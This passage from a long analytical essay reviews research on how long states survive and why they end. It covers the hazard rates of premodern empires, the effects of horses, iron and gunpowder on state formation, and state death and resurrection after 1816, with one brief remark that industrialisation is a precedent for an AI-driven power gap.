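which rises to a peak and then falls, even though no state ever ages. On the MOROS data this model fitted essentially as well as Scheffer's with the same number of parameters. On Seshat it did slightly worse. Wand presents this as a warning about the data and not as a refutation.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, analysed 168 empires from the last five thousand years and again found a constant hazard. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210, close to the 207 that a constant hazard implies for that mean. A standard test showed no significant departure from a constant hazard. The test was lenient because Ciliberti estimated the mean from the same data, but the fit was close enough that a stricter version would probably give the same result.

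Scheffer's critics and supporters mainly disagree about states in their first two centuries. Past that age, all of these studies are compatible with a roughly constant risk, so none gives a reason to think that age makes a state safer.

A stronger claim comes from Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, who fitted one curve to the territory of fourteen empires. In their model, an empire's area x changes at the rate

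dx/dt = r x (1 − e^(αt)),

where t is the number of years since the peak and is negative before it. Growth slows, stops at the peak and turns into decline as the exponential term builds up. They interpret this term as the rising cost of administration and call it the "chronophage", or time-eater. For Britain, α is about 7% a year, and the Colonial Service grew at 5–7% a year, from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

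This is weak evidence that empires must decline. The equation can only produce a rise, a peak and a fall, and Roman and his co-authors chose empires that had all three. They also matched the cost term to a different measure in each case: staff numbers for Britain, state spending for Qing China, and the square root of GDP for Nazi Germany. They smoothed away abrupt losses as probable artefacts of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822. But that loss was abrupt, because Brazil declared independence in 1822. Sudden losses like this are the most relevant cases for whether a state could collapse within a decade.

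### When is a state over?

The typical lifespan depends on what a researcher counts:

| Source | Sample | Typical lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BC to AD 600 | Mean of about 220 years |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires over five thousand years | Mean of 298 years, median of 210 |
| Kemp | States of all sizes | Mean of 326 years |
| Kemp | Empires of over a million square kilometres | Mean of 155 years |
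| Taagepera | Large polities over five thousand years | Median of 130 years at more than half of peak size |

Taagepera's figure is low partly because he left out the years when a polity was still small or had already shrunk. By his measure, only about 25 large polities have lasted more than two centuries, and only China, counted from the start of the Manchu dynasty, and Russia still existed when he wrote.

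*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) required a state to have institutions that could formally impose rules, authority that did not depend on one ruler's charisma, and continuous control of territory beyond a single city. Kemp also considered how far experts agreed. He left out thirty polities, including the Papal States and the Venetian empire, because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. Ciliberti included Venice, which lasted over a thousand years and is one of the five longest-lived cases in his sample.

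For start and end dates, Kemp mostly followed the conventions of historians, who seldom define the end of a state. The full version of MOROS, with over 440 states, therefore includes some endings that were complete collapses and others that were coups, changes of dynasty or Rome's turn from republic to empire. Many of these are changes of regime in which the state carried on. A second version uses a stricter rule, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes as counting a state as ended only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Under that rule, Poland ended in 1795 because it did not regain its independence until 1918, but France did not end in 1940 because the German occupation lasted only until 1944.

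The choice of what counts as one state can change the answer for a whole civilisation. Ciliberti's source treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. According to Scheffer's co-author Chi Xu, Chinese dynasties over the past two millennia have lasted at most around 300 years. That limit may reflect the lifespan of ruling families more than that of the Chinese state, since new dynasties often took over the old one's examinations, ministries and tax registers.

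Convention can also make a slow change look sudden. Scholars often date the collapse of the Bronze Age Mediterranean states to 1177 BC, though it took decades. Byzantium ended in 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, or arguably in 1204, when crusaders sacked it. Kemp describes a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 who could have grown up among soldiers, coins and bathhouses, and at sixty lived in a country where the soldiers were gone and coins and bathhouses were no longer used. An aristocrat in southern France over the same years might have noticed little change beyond paying taxes to someone else.

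These problems bias the averages in opposite directions. Counting coups and new dynasties as deaths makes states look shorter-lived than they were, while missing kingdoms that lasted only fifteen years makes them look longer-lived. Average lifespans also don't show whether states ended together. Three hundred deaths could produce the same average whether they were spread evenly over four thousand years or fell within two centuries. Studies of state deaths since 1816 have firmer dates and clearer rules, but cover a much shorter period.

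### Conquest and collapse

Bennett's simulation models how states ended, which can't be learned from dates alone. It covers Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500 in two-year steps, on a map divided into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres. Each state has farmers, who produce food, and a much smaller class of warriors, who defend the state and try to take land from its neighbours. A state captures a region if it can send 20% more warriors there than the defender can. A state's strength falls with distance because armies need supplies.

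In the model, a state's warrior class keeps growing after rivals or distance stop the state from expanding. When the warriors in some region reach 85% of the number the land can support, they fight over what is left, and the state splits in two. The model also includes steppe nomads, who learn to fight on horseback around 1000 BC and put pressure on nearby farming states. Those states respond by building stronger armies and growing much larger.

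Over 32 runs, about 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within and neighbours annexed the rest. Larger states were more likely to collapse from within, because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them, and all of the very largest did. Small independent states on empty plains lasted around 500 years before their first crisis. The states that formed out of such a crisis lasted only about 200, because they began with more people and filled up sooner.

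The model explains 73% of the variation in where large states existed over the three thousand years. That is a good fit for such a simple model, but it does not show why states collapsed. Bennett adjusted several settings until the results matched history, and the only internal cause of collapse he included was an oversupply of warriors. He left out plagues and nomadic conquests of farming states, such as the Mongol conquest of Song China.

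Real history also has exceptions to the rule about the largest empires. Alexander the Great ruled a much smaller kingdom when he conquered the Persian empire, the largest of its time. Bennett's result still fits Kemp's finding that very large empires did not last as long as states in general, and it suggests that a strong army protects better against neighbours than against rivals at home.

### From a few valleys to almost everywhere

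Individual states kept ending, but states as a type of organisation spread. Taagepera found no evidence of a polity larger than about 10,000 square kilometres much before 3000 BC. Egypt's unification then created one of about 250,000 square kilometres, or 0.2% of the world's land outside Antarctica. By the early 1900s, states claimed all land outside Antarctica.

The spread of states had local reversals. According to Kemp, Cahokia, a city of 10,000–15,000 people near the Mississippi, was on its way to becoming North America's first state around 1050. Its population halved within fifty years of the first signs of trouble, and a little over a century later people had abandoned the city and a wide area around it. No state replaced it until Europeans came. Mycenaean Greece lost its palaces, government and writing around 1200 BC, and states took centuries to return. But these losses were regional,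 and the world has never been without states since the first ones appeared.

States now usually recover from collapse faster than they did in the past. In an interview published in NZCity's *Why do societies collapse and what does it mean for us?* (2025), Kemp said that modern collapses such as those of Somalia and Afghanistan tend to be short-lived because outsiders quickly pay to prop up a new state. Somalia went without an effective central government for more than a decade after 1991, so "quickly" is an overstatement in that case. Outside help also depends on other states being intact and willing to provide it, so it would be much weaker if many states failed at once.

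Carneiro's count of independent political units fell from about half a million in 1500 BC to 193 in 2005, and this fall largely reflects the same spread. Villages kept growing and splitting, but larger units absorbed them faster than they multiplied.

His two figures are not enough to date the single world state he expected. If the number kept falling at the average yearly percentage rate between them, it would reach one around AD 4350. The same calculation from half a million to the 54 sovereign states of 1914 gives about AD 3400. The trend may also change, because hardly any independent villages are left to absorb, and the number can now fall only if states merge or conquer each other.

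The lifespans alone imply that France, Nigeria and every other present state will probably end one day. At past rates, most would end within a few centuries, though those rates come from a world that changed much more slowly. The history of the state form implies that new states would probably replace them, as has nearly always happened. Carneiro's count implies that there would eventually be fewer states, but it mostly reflects states absorbing villages and gives little idea of how often states will absorb each other.

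## What did new weapons do to states before the industrial age?

Average lifespans don't show the periods when many states ended close together. New weapons may explain some of those periods, because a ruler who gets one first can sometimes conquer neighbours who were safe a generation earlier. Before the industrial age, two changes in warfare affected enough states for a pattern to be visible. Horses and iron weapons spread across Eurasia, mostly after 1000 BC, and gunpowder followed after about AD 1300.

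### Horses and iron

Herders on the western steppes of Eurasia bred the ancestors of modern horses. According to *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes*, these horses had reached Anatolia and central Asia by about 2000 BC, and war chariots appeared around the same time. Archers began fighting from horseback roughly a thousand years later, as iron blades became common. Mounted raids pushed farming states to build stronger armies, as in Bennett's simulation, and large states could more easily afford the walls, armour, crossbows and cavalry this took.

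China had well over a hundred states in the eighth century BC. By the fourth century seven large ones had absorbed nearly all the others. In 307 BC the king of Zhao, one of the seven, ordered his soldiers to dress and ride like the nomads on his northern border. This made Zhao a leading military power for about fifty years, but its western rival Qin took its capital in 228 BC and had conquered the remaining states by 221 BC. Cavalry came late, so it explains only part of this consolidation. Chariots, mass infantry and better tax registers account for much of the earlier part.

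To find out whether weapons had this effect in general, the complexity scientist Peter Turchin and a large team used Seshat, the databank that Scheffer and his co-authors also drew on. UCLA Anderson Review's *Testing 17 Theories on the Development of Complex Civilizations* describes their 2022 study. It covered 35 areas in ten world regions and measured three things about whichever society controlled each area: its size, the number of levels in its hierarchy, and how specialised its government was. The team then tried more than 100,000 combinations of factors drawn from 17 theories of why societies grow. Their method, in simplified form, was to fit

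size(t) = a + b × size(t − 1) + g × weapons(t − 1) + other factors,

where t counts centuries. If g is positive, societies with better weapons grew more over the next century than their earlier size would predict. The joint spread of iron weapons and cavalry had the strongest effect of anything they tested. Farming also helped but, as Carneiro had argued, was not enough by itself. In 23% of the areas where farming was common before 500 BC, no state of 100,000 square kilometres had appeared by 1500.

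*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether large states invent better weapons, using records of which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies had. World population, closeness to the Silk Roads, iron and cavalry, and farm yields predicted a society's military technology a century later, and explained about 72% of the variation between societies. A society's size and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. This makes it more likely that weapons led to large states than the reverse, although Turchin and his colleagues accept that their method cannot prove causation.

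Critics doubt the data as well as the causal claim. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) recounts how *Nature* retracted a 2019 study of religion that several of Seshat's founders had based on the databank. The researchers had coded missing evidence as evidence of absence, and the result reversed when others left those entries out. The studies of weapons use the same databank, though not the same coding decisions. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* (2026), by Kradin, a co-author of the 2021 study, compares Turchin's conclusions with separate data on chiefdoms and finds that states formed in more varied ways than a short list of causes suggests.

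The Inca are the hardest case to explain, since they built an enormous empire without iron or cavalry. Turchin's team pointed to their llamas, which could carry supplies. The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026), is sympathetic to this kind of research but thinks llamas explain very little about an empire that large and diverse.

Even if the main result is right, it concerns the state as a form of organization rather than the survival of particular states. When Rome annexed the Konya Plain, in what is now Turkey, the plain's score for size rose because a much larger state now controlled it, even though the small state that had ruled there was gone. Seshat's samples are also a century apart, so a state that fell in a single summer looks the same in the data as one that declined for ninety years.

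### Cannon, fortresses and taxes

A medieval castle could protect a minor ruler against a king, because its high walls held until the besiegers ran out of food or pay. By the 1450s heavy cannon could break these walls in days or weeks. Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls and angled bastions, from which defenders could fire along every face. These fortresses resisted cannon but were expensive to build, and an attacker needed a large army to surround one for months. The French crown fielded perhaps 40,000 men in the 1490s and around 400,000 on paper in the 1690s.

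Rulers paid for this by borrowing from merchants and raising taxes, which required officials, records and soldiers to enforce collection. Once a ruler had these in place, he could afford the next war too. States that could not raise enough money risked conquest. The republic of Siena spent so much on new fortifications in the 1550s that it could not pay for an adequate army. It surrendered in 1555, and Florence absorbed it two years later.

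The sociologist Charles Tilly made this mechanism famous with the line "war made the state, and the state made war". He thought that rulers took money from their populations to win wars, and that this created national states which the rulers did not intend and usually did not foresee. In *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975) he counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. In later work he put the number around 1500 at a little over 200. The difference depends on how independent a bishopric or a free city has to be to count.

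Europe fought wars constantly before 1500, but they did not produce strong states. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) explains this with a model in which war's effect on states depends on how far money determines who wins. In a simplified version, two princes each raise 100 in tax, and one could spend 30 to break the power of local lords who keep part of the revenue, which would raise his income to 150. In peacetime this is worth doing. But suppose a war is coming in which each prince has an even chance of winning, however much money he has, and the winner takes the loser's revenue. The prince would keep the extra 50 only half the time, so he would expect to gain only 25 from spending 30 and would leave the lords alone.

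But if each prince's chance of winning equals his share of their combined revenue, the reform raises his chance from one in two to three in five. His expected revenue rises from 100 to 150, so he goes ahead. If the other prince has stronger lords and breaking them would cost him 60, he still does nothing, and his chance of winning drops to two in five.

On this account, expensive weapons led cohesive states to build tax systems, while divided states dropped out of the competition. Gennaioli and Voth tested this against 374 battles and found that the side with more revenue had a growing advantage as gunpowder warfare developed. Poland fits the account well. Its parliament, where a single noble could veto any law, limited the army to 24,000 men in 1717. Prussia had fewer people but nearly 200,000 soldiers by the 1780s, and it helped Russia and Austria divide Poland between them.

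Karaman and Pamuk (2013) collected data on the tax revenues of twelve European states between 1500 and 1800. They found that war tended to do more for state-building under representative government in urban economies, and under authoritarian government in rural ones.

### The small states that survived

Most small European states did not disappear quickly after 1500, which is evidence that cannon did not doom them. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) maps every European state between 1100 and 1790, counting any unit that could tax, had its own executive and was free of foreign occupation. The average state more than doubled in area between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790.

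Small states were also more likely to survive than large ones. Among states that had already lasted a century, a fairly large one was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a fairly small one, and gunpowder did not measurably change this. Abramson argues that this was because, until the French Revolution, a rich city could hire an army as easily as a king could. Fifteenth-century Venice had 60% more revenue than France. Small states multiplied where trade had produced many towns, from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and large ones formed around the edges of this region.

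These figures give a tiny German county the same weight as France, which is why Taagepera counted an "effective number" of states. Most Europeans in 1790 lived in large states. But someone asking whether a particular state will survive should count each state once, and by that measure a small state in 1500 had a good chance of outlasting a big one. Gennaioli and Voth's argument works better as an explanation of which large states came to dominate than as a prediction that small ones would soon vanish.

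Leagues of cities did disappear, but the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt argued in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) that they lost for reasons other than size. The Hanseatic League, which linked trading towns around the Baltic and North Seas, could fight kings but had no ruler who could make members contribute. Some of its towns stayed out of its war with Denmark in the 1360s, and the most it could do to a town that refused to pay was expel it. The Swabian League of southern German cities raised more than 12,000 infantry in 1385, but three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller force. Abramson attributes the defeat partly to the fact that forty-odd city commissioners had to agree on every manoeuvre.

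Spruyt mainly emphasises the advantages kings had in peacetime. A king could standardise coins, weights and courts across his territory, and could sign a treaty that bound everyone in it. The Hanseatic League would not give English negotiators a definite list of its members. Foreign rulers preferred to deal with someone who could keep a bargain, and towns and princes copied the arrangement that worked. The league held its last general assembly in 1669, though Lübeck, Hamburg and Bremen carried on as independent city-states. So organisations can die out because others will not deal with them, even when nobody conquers them.

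### Constantinople, the Americas, Songhai and Japan

By 1452, no army had broken through the land walls of Constantinople in a thousand years. That year a Hungarian cannon-maker named Orban offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who could not afford him, and then to the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II, who hired him. The siege began in April 1453. Cannon brought down stretches of the wall, and Ottoman infantry stormed the city on 29 May. By then Byzantium was little more than the city and part of southern Greece, so cannon brought an end to a state that had already been shrinking for centuries.

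Disease, local allies and Spanish weapons together brought down the states of Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Smallpox had reached the city in 1520, killing the new emperor and many defenders. Tlaxcala, a rival state the Aztecs had failed to conquer, and other local enemies gave Cortés tens of thousands of fighters. The Spaniards had steel swords, horses, cannon and a small fleet on the lake around the city.

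The best evidence on what the weapons did by themselves comes from cases where the Spanish lacked some other advantage. In June 1520, before the smallpox arrived, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the capital and killed several hundred of his men, although he already had Tlaxcalan help. The Mapuche of southern Chile faced the same weapons and suffered from European diseases, but they had no emperor to capture and soon rode horses themselves. They kept most of their land for nearly three centuries.

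Weapons mattered more at the start of the conquest of Peru. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca and killed thousands of his attendants without losing a Spaniard. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and peoples whom the Inca had conquered soon joined the Spaniards. A remnant of the Inca state held out in the forest at Vilcabamba until 1572. Superior weapons probably made a few hundred foreigners worth having as allies, the allies won the wars, and disease did most to prevent a recovery. The Spanish crown took over much of the Aztec tribute system and the Inca labour draft, so the people of both empires went on living under a state.

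In 1591 the sultan of Morocco sent about 4,000 men, many of them with firearms, across the Sahara against Songhai, the largest state in West Africa. At Tondibi in March they defeated a Songhai army several times their size. Songhai, which had recently been through a war over the succession, never recovered from the defeat. The Moroccans held Timbuktu and a few other river towns, but their commanders gradually stopped obeying Morocco, and smaller states and self-governing peoples took over the rest of the territory.

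In Japan, guns helped build a state. Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war among scores of warlords who taxed and fought much like independent rulers. Japanese smiths were soon making their own. Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners to win the battle of Nagashino in 1575, and his successor Toyotomi Hideyoshi finished unifying the country in 1590.

Hideyoshi ordered Japan's farmers to hand in their weapons in 1588, and in 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled until the 1860s, began to license gunmaking. Lords kept their arsenals and farmers shot at wild boar, so popular accounts in which Japan gave up the gun go too far. The shoguns were able to control guns because they had already defeated their rivals. With no serious rival at home or nearby, they also had little reason to improve their guns.

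### Were the weapons European?

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that historians have given European weapons far too much credit for European expansion before about 1800. The large drilled armies and huge fortresses of European warfare hardly ever went overseas. Private adventurers or trading companies ran many of the expeditions, which were small and depended on local allies and credit. In Africa and Asia, Europeans mostly held ports and islands, often with the permission of much stronger rulers. The English East India Company lost a war with the Mughal empire in the 1680s and had to ask for a pardon. The Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong took Taiwan from the Dutch in 1662.

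Sharman is largely right about who conquered whom. The Mapuche and the expulsion of Cortés fit his argument, and the greatest conquerors of the period were the Ottomans, the Mughals and the Manchu rulers of China. But his argument is against a European monopoly on effective warfare, and only partly against the importance of gunpowder. Ottomans used cannon at Constantinople, Moroccans used guns against Songhai, and Babur's guns helped him beat a much larger army in the 1526 battle that began the Mughal empire. Sharman's case is weaker for Peru, where steel and horses decided the first encounter, and it does not cover the nineteenth century, when industrial states conquered much of Africa and Asia.

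### How many states, and how quickly?

Tilly's figures of 500 political units in 1500 and 25 in 1900 imply that Europe lost about 7% of them per decade. Starting from 200 instead gives about 5%. If states ended at a constant rate, the 326-year average lifespan that Kemp found would mean losing about 3% per decade. If gunpowder caused the whole difference, it roughly doubled the usual rate, and more than nine in ten states would still survive any given decade.

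The losses came unevenly, though. In central Europe, Abramson's count of states was still rising in the eighteenth century. Then, in February 1803, under pressure from Napoleon, the Holy Roman Empire abolished more than a hundred of its member territories. Dozens more lost their independence in 1806, when the empire dissolved. Of some 300 German states in 1789, about 39 remained in 1815. Cannon were centuries old by then, but now France could conscript enormous armies, and the larger German rulers stood to gain by dividing up their smaller neighbours. Most of the states in a region could disappear within a few years once the great powers stopped protecting them.

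Single states often fell even faster. The Aztec empire lasted two years after Cortés landed, and Songhai collapsed after one battle. But famous collapses are a biased sample, because they leave out states that survived similar defeats. Ottoman cannon crushed the army of Safavid Persia at Chaldiran in 1514, and the Safavids then adopted more guns and ruled until 1722. No state that collapsed quickly did so because of a new weapon alone. Each also had a recent civil war, hostile subjects, a long decline or a coalition of enemies.

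New weapons usually strengthened the state as a form of political organization. The surviving states in China, Europe and Japan taxed and governed more closely than the ones they had replaced. More broadly, *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have become more complex more often than they have become simpler. Society became simpler in Songhai's territory but more complex in Hawaii. Separate chiefs ruled the Hawaiian islands when James Cook's ships arrived in 1778, and by 1810 one of them, Kamehameha, had used Western guns to unite the islands into a single kingdom.

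## Which states survived the industrial age?

Until about 1800, a well-organised state in Asia or Africa could usually keep European armies near the coast. Industry changed this within three generations. Steamships carried troops up rivers, quinine kept soldiers alive in malarial country, and by the 1880s machine guns and quick-loading rifles let a few thousand men beat much larger armies. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed about 11,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which then ruled most of Sudan, and lost fewer than fifty of its own. No earlier change had opened such a wide gap in power between states so quickly, so industrialisation is the closest precedent for what a gap opened by AI might do.

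### Fazal's count

*State Death in the International System* (2004), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, was the first systematic study of which modern states ended and why. Fazal started from the Correlates of War list, a register of states since 1816 that researchers use for many statistics about war. She then searched British and French archives for treaties and added states that were missing from the register, as she explains in *State Membership in the International System*. Her list covers roughly 200 states.

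Fazal considers a state dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She writes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that a state disappeared about once every three years between 1816 and 1945, when the world had a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death*.

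These figures imply a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year, or 5% a decade, since a third of today's total is about 65 states and one died every three years. The rate for Kemp's premodern states was about 3% a decade.

Fazal used event-history analysis, a form of survival analysis that allows for differences between states. In a common version, the hazard is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) e^(βx),

where h₀(t) is the ordinary hazard at age t, x is 1 for a state with some feature and 0 for a state without it, and β measures how much the feature matters. Suppose the ordinary hazard is 0.5% a year and the feature doubles it. After fifty years, about 22% of ordinary states and 39% of those with the feature would have ended.

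Fazal's argument centres on buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 after fighting both China and Russia for influence there. Fazal found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, even after she allowed for power and alliances.

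She found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. Costa Rica, for example, stayed independent through the 1930s and 1940s, while Austria, which was much stronger but had a much more dangerous neighbour, lost its independence in 1938. But her list covers only some of the African and Asian states that faced industrial armies, so it can't show how much the industrial gap mattered.

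### The states that the register left out

The Correlates of War register has 23 states for 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. For the early period it counted only states that hosted British and French diplomats of at least chargé d'affaires rank, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths dropped that rule and count about 219 states for 1820. By their count in *Before Colonization* (2025), the world had more states in 1825 than it has today.

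*Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013) describes an earlier version of the dataset, which had 134 states in 1816. The number fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century and reached its lowest point in 1912. That version left out states with fewer than 100,000 people. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) lowered the threshold to 10,000. A state also needed autonomy over a specific population and sovereignty that was either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant outsiders.

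The revision added 120 states, all of which have ended. The last to end was the sultanate of Aussa, in what is now Ethiopia, in 1944. Fifty-six ended between 1881 and 1911, mostly as European powers divided Africa and completed their conquests in South-East Asia. Another ten, all in northern Germany, ended between 18 and 21 August 1866, when they joined a confederation under Prussia.

The first version of the wider list had 363 states and the second has 482. About 195 states in each version still existed at the end, so around 46% of the states in the first version had ended and around 60% of those in the second. If about 270 of the endings came before 1945, roughly two states ended each year, compared with one every three years in Fazal's count.

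The wider list also had more states at risk. If an average of 140 existed at a time, a state's risk of dying was about 1.5% a year, or 14% a decade, nearly three times the rate from Fazal's figures. An average of 180 would still give about 11% a decade.

The lists differ so much because the rule for getting onto the older one was connected with survival. Fazal noticed that African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states from Sindh to Punjab but never opened missions there, and the lack of a mission often preceded an invasion. A list that includes only states with British and French diplomats therefore omits many of the states that Britain and France were about to conquer, and so understates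 how often states died.

The wider list has problems too. It gives a state the size of a market town the same weight as China, and it counts the small Balinese kingdom of Gianyar three times, because Gianyar lost its independence and regained it twice. It also treats a state as ended once it lost sovereignty, even if its ruler stayed. Jaisalmer, in north-western India, ends in 1818, when it came under British protection, but its princes kept governing until the 1940s. Lemke's *How States Die* adds governments that no foreign state recognised, which makes the number of states much larger still.

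Most of the non-Western states that Butcher and Griffiths studied had vague borders and ruled through vassals, who had a lot of freedom. War and trade broke up central control in these regions as often as they strengthened it, whereas in Tilly's account of Europe, war built central governments. Revenue from pepper, for instance, helped the sultanates of Deli and Asahan on Sumatra to break away from their overlord, Siak. Such loose control may have made these states easier to take apart, since a colonial power could sign a treaty with a vassal without asking the overlord.

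### Japan after 1853

Japan, Qing China, Siam (now Thailand) and Ethiopia faced industrial powers that could beat them in battle, but none became a formal colony in the nineteenth century.

| State | Warning | New technology | Outside protection | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11 years from Britain's defeat of China to the arrival of American warships | Bought, then made at home | Little, though Western powers were busy elsewhere | The emperor, and many samurai as officials |
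| Qing China | 53 years from that defeat to a worse one by Japan | Arsenals and fleets under provincial governors | Rival powers blocked one another | Most of the borders, and the foreign debts |
| Siam | 67 years from Britain's first defeat of Burma to a French attack on Siam | New ministries more than new weapons | Britain and France wanted a buffer | The dynasty |
| Ethiopia | 28 years from a British invasion to the decisive battle with Italy | Imported rifles | The League of Nations, which failed in 1935 | The monarchy and the church |

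Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy reached Japan with four warships in July 1853. Dutch merchants had told the Tokugawa shoguns how easily Britain had beaten China, and the Dutch had also warned them that an American fleet was coming, but the shoguns had no navy that could stop it. Under treaties signed in 1858, foreigners in Japan answered to their own consuls' courts, and the Japanese government could not set its own tariffs.

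Two of Japan's great domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought Western warships in 1863 and 1864 and lost. They then bought Western weapons and overthrew the shogun in 1868, in the name of the emperor. The new government abolished all the domains in 1871 and replaced their lords with appointed governors. It introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's monopoly on fighting. In 1876 it banned samurai from wearing swords and replaced their hereditary stipends with government bonds. Samurai in Satsuma rebelled the following year, and an army that included many conscripted farmers defeated them.

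Japan kept its independence by abolishing much of its old order in under ten years, including the shogunate, the domains and the legal privileges of a class of nearly two million people. Under Fazal's definition, the state survived because no foreign state took over its foreign policy. If a state is its central institutions, though, the Tokugawa state ended in 1868 and a different one replaced it. A forecaster in 1853 who expected Japan's governing institutions to last would have been wrong about nearly all of them except the monarchy.

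The reforms worked. Japan beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911. By then it had annexed Korea.

### China, Siam and Ethiopia

China had the same warning as Japan and more time to use it. Its governors built arsenals, shipyards and a modern fleet from the 1860s. But the court depended on officials who had studied for years to pass examinations in the Confucian classics, and who stood to lose from deeper reform. Powerful governors also looked after their own forces, so when Japan attacked in 1894, one northern fleet did most of the fighting at sea. The court finally abolished the examinations in 1905 and built a modern army. In October 1911, soldiers from that army started the revolution that ended the dynasty four months later.

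China itself was never a colony. Britain, Russia, France, Germany and Japan all held ports or spheres of influence there, and each would have resisted an attempt by another to take the whole country. The republic that replaced the Qing dynasty in 1912 claimed its borders and accepted its debts, but lost control of Outer Mongolia and Tibet, and from 1916 warlords ran much of the rest. By Fazal's definition the Chinese state survived all this, though a list that counts each dynasty as a state would record a state death in 1912.

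Siam lay between British Burma and French Indochina, so by Fazal's argument it would have been in serious danger. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok and made Siam give up its claims east of the Mekong. Butcher and Griffiths's list gives the same year as the end of the kingdom of Luang Phrabang, which had paid tribute to Siam. Three years later Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river basin without the other's consent. Fazal allows for rare buffer states that survive because something restrains their neighbours, and Siam seems to be one of them. King Chulalongkorn also replaced hereditary provincial lords with salaried officials, which made it harder for a foreign power to claim that nobody governed the territory.

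Ethiopia secured its independence in battle. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and at Adwa on 1 March 1896 about 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian army of fewer than 18,000. Menelik's armies also conquered smaller neighbours such as Gomma, which is on the wider list, and Ethiopia took over Aussa decades later. But Ethiopia imported most of its weapons, so it fell behind Italy militarily again. In 1935 Italy returned with tanks, aircraft and mustard gas, and it took the capital in seven months.

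The four famous survivors are a biased sample because they leave out states that reformed and were still conquered. The Merina kingdom of Madagascar also had schools, British military instructors and treaties with Western governments. In 1890 Britain accepted French control of Madagascar in return for French acceptance of British control of Zanzibar, and a French army took the Merina capital in 1895. Reform was probably not enough unless a rival power would object to the conquest.

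Bargains like the one over Madagascar were common. Goettlich (2025) shows in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that European empires took no territory from one another's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, while they conquered non-Europeans with great violence. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, but settled the dispute by agreement. The rules that empires followed with one another protected colonies because they belonged to Europeans, and did not protect the people who already lived there.

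### States that came back

Some states that died were later restored, which researchers call resurrection. Fazal found that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 came back, and that nationalist resistance to the conqueror was an important predictor of resurrection. Ethiopia returned after five years, when British and Ethiopian forces drove out the Italians in 1941.

Japan ruled Korea until 1945, and two Korean states were founded in 1948. Neither restored the monarchy, and South Korea employed many police officers who had worked for the Japanese. The Korean nation survived Japanese rule much better than the Korean state did. Cambodia kept more of its old institutions. Its kings stayed on the throne under French protection from 1863, and the same dynasty was reigning when Cambodia became independent in 1953.

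Resurrection looks much rarer on the wider list. Of the 120 states that Butcher and Griffiths added in 2020, Tonga and Fiji clearly returned as independent countries. Nearly all the others became parts of larger states, many with borders drawn by colonial officials. Ankole, Bunyoro and Toro are now in Uganda, and Adamawa is split between Nigeria and Cameroon.

Most returns also depended on the conqueror losing a war or deciding to leave. Korea regained its independence because the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies defeated Japan. A conqueror that no other state could defeat would be under much less pressure to give up territory.

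### Why did conquest nearly stop?

Fazal finds that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. At the earlier rate, about sixty of the states that have existed since then would have died by now. North Vietnam did conquer South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq held Kuwait for seven months in 1990–91. Fazal also counts some occupations as state deaths, including those after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, but those invaders did not want to keep the land.

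Smaller conquests never stopped. The political scientist Dan Altman has collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Taking Territory*. Since 1945 attackers have tended to seize a small area quickly and hope that the victim won't fight for it. So the fall in state deaths reflects attackers trying to take less territory, as well as trying less often.

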